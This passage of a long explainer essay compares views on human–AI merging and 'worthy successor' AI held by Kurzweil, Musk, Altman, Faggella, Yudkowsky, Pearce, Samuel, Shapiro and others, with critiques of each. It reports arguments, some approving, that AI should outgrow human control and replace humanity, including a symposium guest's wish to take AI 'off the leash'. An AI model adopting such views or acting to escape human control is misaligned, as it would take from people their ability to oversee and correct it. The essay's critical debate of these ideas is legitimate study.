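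Musk's and Altman's arguments for merging mostly belong under progression, while Kurzweil belongs partly to both groups. Nobody has asked all of these men the same four questions, so several of the answers below are inferences.

| | Kurzweil | Musk | Altman | Faggella |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is merging for? | Expanding the person | Keeping people relevant and safe | Preventing a fight between species | Raising human abilities for a time, and perhaps helping to build AGI |
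| Do humans stay in charge? | Yes, if they upgrade | He hoped so in 2017 and now doubts it | They share control as part of one team | No |
| Is the end state still human? | Yes, on his broad definition | Partly, if human drives set the aims | Probably not | No |
| Could an AI with no human ancestor be as good an heir? | Probably, since he counts such machines as human | Unclear since October 2026 | Probably not | Yes, if it is worthy |

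They agree most about how small a share of intelligence will be biological. Musk has said that biological intelligence will soon be less than 1 percent of all intelligence on Earth, and Kurzweil's forecast implies a far smaller share within each merged mind. They also agree that competition will push people to merge. The entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix told the TED conference in April 2026 that a colleague will get a brain chip first and that "the advantages of integration will be hard to compete with", according to a Politico article that caltrek (2026) quotes in *BCIs & Neurotechnology News and Discussions*. Faggella made the same prediction about rival companies in 2013.

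Faggella and Kurzweil disagree about control. Faggella told Koetsier that nobody lets goldfinches set policy on criminal law or sewers, and that he could not see what his own intelligence would add among computers the size of planets. This argument works well against keeping unenhanced humans in control, but less well against Kurzweil, whose merged human would have a planet-sized computer as part of the mind. To answer Kurzweil, Faggella must also argue that the human part of such a mind would contribute almost nothing.

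On the question of humanity's heirs, Musk was once firmly on the human side. He fell out with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who called him a "speciesist" for worrying about humanity's future, and says he started OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. In 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a translation of the Tablet interview, he still places himself on the human team, whereas Faggella's standard for heirs does not include ancestry.

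Human ancestry might still be useful to Faggella as evidence that an AI is conscious. He told Koetsier that getting "closer to the neurons" may help ensure that AGI is conscious to some degree. If nobody can tell whether an AI built from scratch feels anything, a successor developed from human brains is probably the safer choice, even for someone who doesn't care about descent.

### Torres on two kinds of successor

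The philosopher Émile Torres thinks the argument over AI heirs distracts from how much the two sides share. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, published the day after Musk's bootloader post, Torres (2026) objects to "AI successionism" as the popular term for the view that AI should inherit the world even if humanity ends. Torres argues that most Silicon Valley believers in a posthuman future reject that view and want to become posthuman themselves, with uploaded minds and an obedient superintelligence to help them. AI successionists would accept machines built from scratch that displace people. Torres considers both groups "pro-extinctionist" and worries that a label for only one of them lets the other escape notice.

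Some people want posthumans to exist alongside ordinary humans, which Torres calls the coexistence view. Torres finds it implausible because humans would be useless to posthumans and would use up resources that posthumans wanted. Those resources might be a very small share of the total, however. Earth receives about one two-billionth of the sun's light, so a civilization that captured the rest would lose very little by leaving the planet alone. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has answered similar arguments by saying that billionaires do not give money away just because they would not miss it. Merging might help here, because posthumans who remembered being human might be more generous than an alien machine, though people have often treated their own relatives badly.

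Torres has a stronger case against Altman, who wrote about fading away and designing descendants, than against Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In the passages Torres quotes, Amodei says only that uploading and radical changes to human biology may become possible, and that uploading carries risks. Someone can expect a technology, or even want it without foreseeing where it leads, and still not want the species to end. Torres makes a better criticism about access in the July article, doubting that the rich would let everyone else merge and quoting Kurzweil's warning that people who refuse upgrades "won't be around for very long to influence the debate". If Torres is right, merging might keep some humans central by pushing the rest aside.

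The classification narrows the gap between Faggella and the merger advocates. Both expect beings that are no longer human in form to run the future, and Musk now shares Faggella's doubt that people can control them. A gap remains because Kurzweil and Altman want those beings to include people alive today. Suppose engineers could build a conscious and admirable AI by 2030, but not a safe way to merge with it until 2050. Kurzweil, who will turn 82 in 2030, would have good reason to want the interface first. Faggella might also wait, out of kindness to the people alive at the time, but his definition of a worthy successor would not require it.

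## What guests and critics said in 2025 and 2026

### Enhancement as a safety measure

Eliezer Yudkowsky also wants people to improve themselves before anyone builds AGI, but his reason is that he expects AGI to kill everyone otherwise. Faggella published their interview, *Eliezer Yudkowsky: Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*, on The Trajectory on January 24, 2025. He placed it in his series on AGI governance, not the one on worthy successors.

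Yudkowsky's reasoning starts from alignment, the problem of building an AI whose goals are the ones its makers intended. He doesn't expect today's researchers to solve it within a few years. He would halt work on AGI and use the time to produce people clever enough to solve it. tsvibt (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, describes this as Yudkowsky's main way out once someone has "unstably delayed" AGI. An unstable ban will eventually fail, so somebody has to use the time before it does.

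In Yudkowsky's plan, governments delay AGI, and enhancement is meant to change what happens when it arrives. He thinks a pause without enhancement would mostly postpone the disaster. Faggella, by contrast, argues that merging only postpones the end of the human form. Yudkowsky's enhanced people would also not have to merge with a machine. Someone with an IQ of 200 would still have a biological brain and probably a recognizably human mind.

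tsvibt supports the plan with the reversal test, which Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised to expose bias toward the status quo. Would making people less intelligent reduce the risk of extinction? tsvibt thinks not. It would also be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the safest, so raising it would probably help. The first step is less obvious than tsvibt suggests, because a duller humanity might have taken another century to invent AGI. Cleverer people could also build dangerous AI sooner, and Yudkowsky's plan guards against that only while the ban holds.

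Yudkowsky does not claim that enhanced people could keep up with AI. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a page on the website for his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, firmly answers no, even for brain-computer interfaces. It compares enhanced humans to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, which could not have competed with the Model T. A horse as fast as a racing car is possible in principle, but engineers will build the racing car first. This argument supports Faggella and counts against Musk's hope that implants will let people keep pace.

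Timing is also a serious problem for Yudkowsky. On the LessWrong post *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, a commenter whose company works on gene editing estimates that it will be possible to create healthy, kind "supergeniuses" in five to eight years. The children would then need a couple of decades to grow up, so the pause would have to last at least about 25 years. Another commenter can barely see a route to any ban, let alone one that stops reckless developers for ten or twenty years.

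The faster methods have their own dangers. One commenter objects that any silicon good enough to upgrade a brain could be made into a superintelligence without the brain. Uploads would skip childhood, but the gene-editing contributor worries that they could make a million copies of themselves in a few hours. Edited humans are comparatively safe because the process is slow, but that also makes them likely to arrive too late.

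Faggella could accept much of this plan. He told Koetsier that he would spend a while on enhancement first, and wiser or cleverer people would be better judges of whether a successor was conscious and worthy. But Yudkowsky wants those people to build an AI that carries out what humans value, while Faggella wants them to build one that deserves to take over from humans.

### Neurobiology as a bridge

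Ed Boyden, a neuroscientist at MIT, helped develop optogenetics, a technique for switching genetically altered neurons on and off with light. In *Ed Boyden*, an August 2025 episode, Faggella presents neurobiology as "a bridge to a worthy successor" and stresses Boyden's commitment to "ground truth". Boyden means that people who build an intelligence must start from reality and check their work against it, instead of only simulating.

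His laboratory tries to supply that evidence. In 2015 it showed that brain tissue soaked in a swelling gel expands about 4.5-fold in each direction, so an ordinary microscope can show details that would otherwise blur. According to Foresight Institute's *Ed Boyden*, one of the group's ultimate goals is to simulate entire brains accurately, starting with small brains such as those of worms and fish. Core Memory's *The Grand Quest To Simulate Life* (2026) includes his doubts about large language models.

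If such research showed how brains produce experience, engineers could use that knowledge to help build a successor AI that didn't develop from any human mind. That would suit Faggella but wouldn't help Kurzweil, who wants to survive.

Ground truth also cannot show whether a simulated fish feels anything. A scientist can compare the firing of its neurons with the firing of a real fish's neurons, but even if every measurement matched, nobody could compare the simulated fish's experience with the real one's.

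### Wisdom, cyborgs and the role of humans

David Dalrymple, a computer scientist known as Davidad, disputed Faggella's standard for a successor in August 2026. He had recently left ARIA, a British research agency, where he led work on AI whose safety could be verified mathematically. In Faggella's summary, Davidad argues that a worthy successor needs wisdom, not intelligence, sentience or survival. Just as knowledge is a grasp of descriptive facts, he defines wisdom as a grasp of normative facts, or facts about what is good or what someone ought to do. In his view, spreading intelligence and power across the cosmos matters only insofar as it also spreads wisdom.

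This reverses Faggella's definition, in which capability and survival come first and moral value follows from them. Davidad would see little point in a civilization that filled the galaxy with marvelous engineering but had no idea what any of it was for, while under Faggella's definition that civilization seems to have at least some value.

Davidad's standard depends on moral realism, the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them. If there were no such facts, calling a successor wise would only mean that it agreed with the person judging it. Even if moral realism is true, humans would find wisdom hard to recognize. They can check a machine's proof line by line, but a moral insight far beyond theirs might look exactly like a moral error. Davidad's current research, described in The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, aims for AIs that cultivate wisdom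 and an ever wider scope of care, and that increasingly design later generations to do the same. Even if the first generation passed every human test, people would have to trust its judgment about the next.

He and Faggella also discussed whether AI companies train their models to deceive by forcing them to deny self-awareness. If training determines what a model reports about its experience, both its claims and its denials of consciousness are poor evidence. Faggella would then lose the easiest way to find out whether a successor is conscious, which is to ask it.

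Davidad also refused to assign all humans a single future, whether as "steward of the flame" or as "ward of the cosmos", living under a guardian's protection. Some people might merge and help shape what comes next, while others retired in comfort. The human form could then end for the first group and continue for the second, but only as long as the guardians allowed it.

Connor Glass, who appeared two weeks later, sees a more active future for humans. His company, Phantom Neuro, makes implants that connect to the peripheral nerves, which lie outside the brain and spinal cord. Glass told Faggella that biological evolution has effectively reached its limit and that humanity's next stage is the cyborg rather than the pure robot. He expects implants rather than wearable devices to bring this about, and he says he is on "team human".

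His claim about a ceiling supports Faggella's argument more than it supports the human team. If biology can't improve and machines can, cyborgs are probably a stage on the way to robots. But the ceiling may not exist, since most adults in northern Europe can digest milk because of a mutation that spread within the last 10,000 years. The gene-editing contributor on LessWrong thinks existing human genes could be combined to produce minds far beyond any that have lived, though he concedes that the body would impose limits well before the highest numbers he mentions.

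Glass's own field also offers a much milder kind of cyborg. An implant in a limb can let an amputee move a robotic hand without changing how that person thinks, but it would not help them follow what a superintelligence was doing. Glass warns AGI builders against both moving too fast without bounds and moving too slowly to stay competitive. Companies would struggle to heed both warnings, since their rivals largely determine what counts as too slow.

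Glass believes that AI already meets his definition of life. A week earlier, the complexity theorist Stuart Kauffman had told Faggella that living things build themselves out of real matter, whereas computers only move symbols. By Kauffman's definition, an upload would presumably not be alive, but a cyborg would be. Faggella will struggle to say what the flame of life is as long as his guests disagree about which things are alive.

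In September the evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry said the real danger of advanced AI is evolvability, the capacity to evolve, rather than superintelligence or consciousness. If AIs copied themselves with small variations and the ones that spread best became the most common, a worthy successor's descendants might be good at spreading but not worthy. A merged human's descendants would face the same pressure.

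### Whether a digital mind is possible

In the September 25, 2026 episode, David Pearce raised an objection that would rule out conscious uploads. He considers "digital mind" an oxymoron and explains why in an interview in *The Hedonistic Imperative* (Pearce and Joy, 2025).

Pearce starts with the unity of experience. Someone watching a red ball roll past sees one moving red thing, although different groups of neurons handle its color, shape and motion. Philosophers call this joining "phenomenal binding". Pearce thinks that experience is the intrinsic nature of all physical things, which would explain why a neuron might have a speck of it, but not why a brain is more than billions of separate specks. He believes that classical physics cannot explain binding, and that quantum superpositions, in which several possibilities form a single physical state, produce it.

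Pearce asks his readers to imagine replacing each one and zero in an ordinary computer with a tiny pixel of experience, then running the same program. Because the computer keeps its ones and zeros separate, he argues, the pixels never join up, however fast or complicated the program is, so the machine has no point of view and feels neither pleasure nor pain. The same would be true of a program that emulated a whole human brain, which might describe its childhood fondly without any experience of remembering it.

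The argument moves too quickly from the lack of an accepted classical explanation to the claim that there can't be one. It also faces a physical objection from Max Tegmark, who calculated in 2000 that superpositions in neurons would break down within about a ten-trillionth of a second, while neurons take around a thousandth of a second to fire. Pearce proposes to settle the matter by experiment, looking in the nervous system for the interference pattern his theory predicts and checking whether its structure matches that of experience. He deserves credit for this, since most theories of consciousness offer no such test.

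He says that binding is a computational superpower, and that a classical machine could imitate a person's behavior only if it were impossibly large. He would have to give up at least that claim if a computer of feasible size ran a brain emulation that behaved just like the original person. But the emulation might still not be conscious according to other theories. Neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory also implies that conventional computers have almost no consciousness, whatever software they run, because of how their circuits are wired.

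Pearce's theory, if correct, matters a great deal for Faggella's position. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) expects that people who want to match the speed and capacity of machines will probably have to dispense with their "biological core entirely", by gradual replacement or by scanning. On Pearce's theory, that would extinguish the mind. A digital successor would carry no flame, and if consciousness is what matters, only the biological part of a merged being would be worth having, however small it became.

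In *Humans and Intelligent Machines* (2020), Pearce argues that full superintelligence requires mastery of the subjective side of the mind as well as the formal side. He expects "our neurochipped and genetically-enhanced descendants" to achieve it, and he told Joy that archaic humans should be "reprogrammed or retired". He and Faggella can therefore agree that the human form should end but disagree completely about what should come after it.

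They also disagree about value, since Pearce is a negative utilitarian. He admits that nonexistence would have been better than life as it has been, but points out that boredom and disappointment are also forms of suffering. He argues that beings who do exist would have to be extraordinarily happy to feel no trace of either. He can therefore answer the charge that his future would be joyless, but his argument gives no reason to create those beings.

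### The humanist objection

Faggella had already heard a plainer objection in September 2025, at an invitation-only symposium on the worthy successor that he organized at the New York Academy of Sciences. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended, and described the symposium in Vox in May 2026, in *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*. Other attendees included staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and Brad Carson, a former congressman and Under Secretary of the Army who has also been a guest on Faggella's podcast.

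Carson told the audience, "I want AI to be a tool that allows human flourishing!" Faggella called him brave and said he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". In his own talk, Faggella said people could ask questions that "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes", or ask cosmic ones. He invited the audience to consider that consciousness might be the most precious thing in the universe, and that AI might carry it further than humans can and enjoy kinds of bliss humans could never imagine.

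The remark about humans' 23 pairs of chromosomes works against someone who thinks human DNA is valuable in itself, but Carson's plea doesn't require that belief. He can want AI to serve people because people are here and have lives to lead. His position is secure if AI feels nothing, since a machine without experience has no interests, but it is harder to defend if AI is conscious, because keeping a conscious being as a tool looks like slavery. Even then, Carson could ask companies not to build conscious AI, which would avoid creating either a conscious servant or a conscious successor to humanity.

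Samuel made a deeper objection in Vox, arguing that value is "always value to someone" and doesn't come from a cosmic vantage point, and that humans are valuable to themselves. Faggella could correctly reply that a conscious successor's life would be valuable to the successor, but that doesn't show that existing people should give up their future so that someone else can have one. Many people who think it good to have happy children would still deny that anyone must die to make room for them. Faggella needs a reason why the good of beings who don't yet exist outweighs the losses of people who do, and the image of the torch doesn't supply one.

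After the talks, some guests went for drinks on a hotel balcony. A biologist wanted to let AI work out how to merge with humans and then "take it off the leash", so that it controlled its own evolution and humanity's. He said only a select group of people would make the transition. A researcher from a large AI company didn't mind if nobody did, because AI had learned from human text and the human spirit would live on in that sense. The biologist was describing the kind of exclusive merger that Torres fears, though neither man was speaking for Faggella.

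Samuel does not want to stop the human form from changing, and she accepts that people may look very different in a thousand or a million years. She finds Pope Leo's appeal to "remain profoundly human" insufficient because humans have always changed themselves, and farming even reshaped their jaws. She wants a humanism that helps people judge which changes to welcome. She and Faggella disagree less about whether the human form will last than about who should choose the changes and for whose benefit. Samuel later told Illing, who hosts Vox's podcast The Gray Area, that successionism borrows from old religious ideas of salvation and that AI is a dangerous thing to worship.

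The writer David Shapiro once held a view close to Faggella's. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, an essay from November 14, Shapiro (2026) still grants that machines will surpass people in practically every meaningful ability, but denies that they will or should replace humanity. His first reason is that people want to go on existing, so there is "no money to be made on a replacement for humanity". But investors don't have to fund a replacement for all of humanity when they can fund replacements for accountants, drivers and programmers one at a time. Shapiro considers this kind of gradual loss, through many small compromises and implants, but says only that he isn't convinced.

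Shapiro is more convincing when he asks why enhancement should lead away from the human form. He says some people may use superintelligence to become "hyper-human", as healthy and beautiful as gods but still human in shape. He calls humanity a "metastable attractor state", which roughly means a condition things tend to settle into and leave only under a strong enough push. Cosmetic surgery offers some support, since most patients want to look like younger or more attractive humans, not something new. But Faggella expects the push to come from competition, and a perfect body would do little to help someone compete with a machine for work or power.

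Shapiro also accuses Faggella of misanthropy, saying his view treats humanity as inferior, unworthy and irredeemable. Faggella's argument needs only the claim that humanity is inferior. Someone can admire humans and still think a better being is possible, and Faggella has said he hopes people bow out pleasantly. Shapiro's better question is why superiority should entitle anything to take over the cosmos. Faggella's remark to Koetsier that nobody lets goldfinches set policy on sewers explains why humans might be poor rulers of a world full of greater minds, but not why those minds should rule humans.
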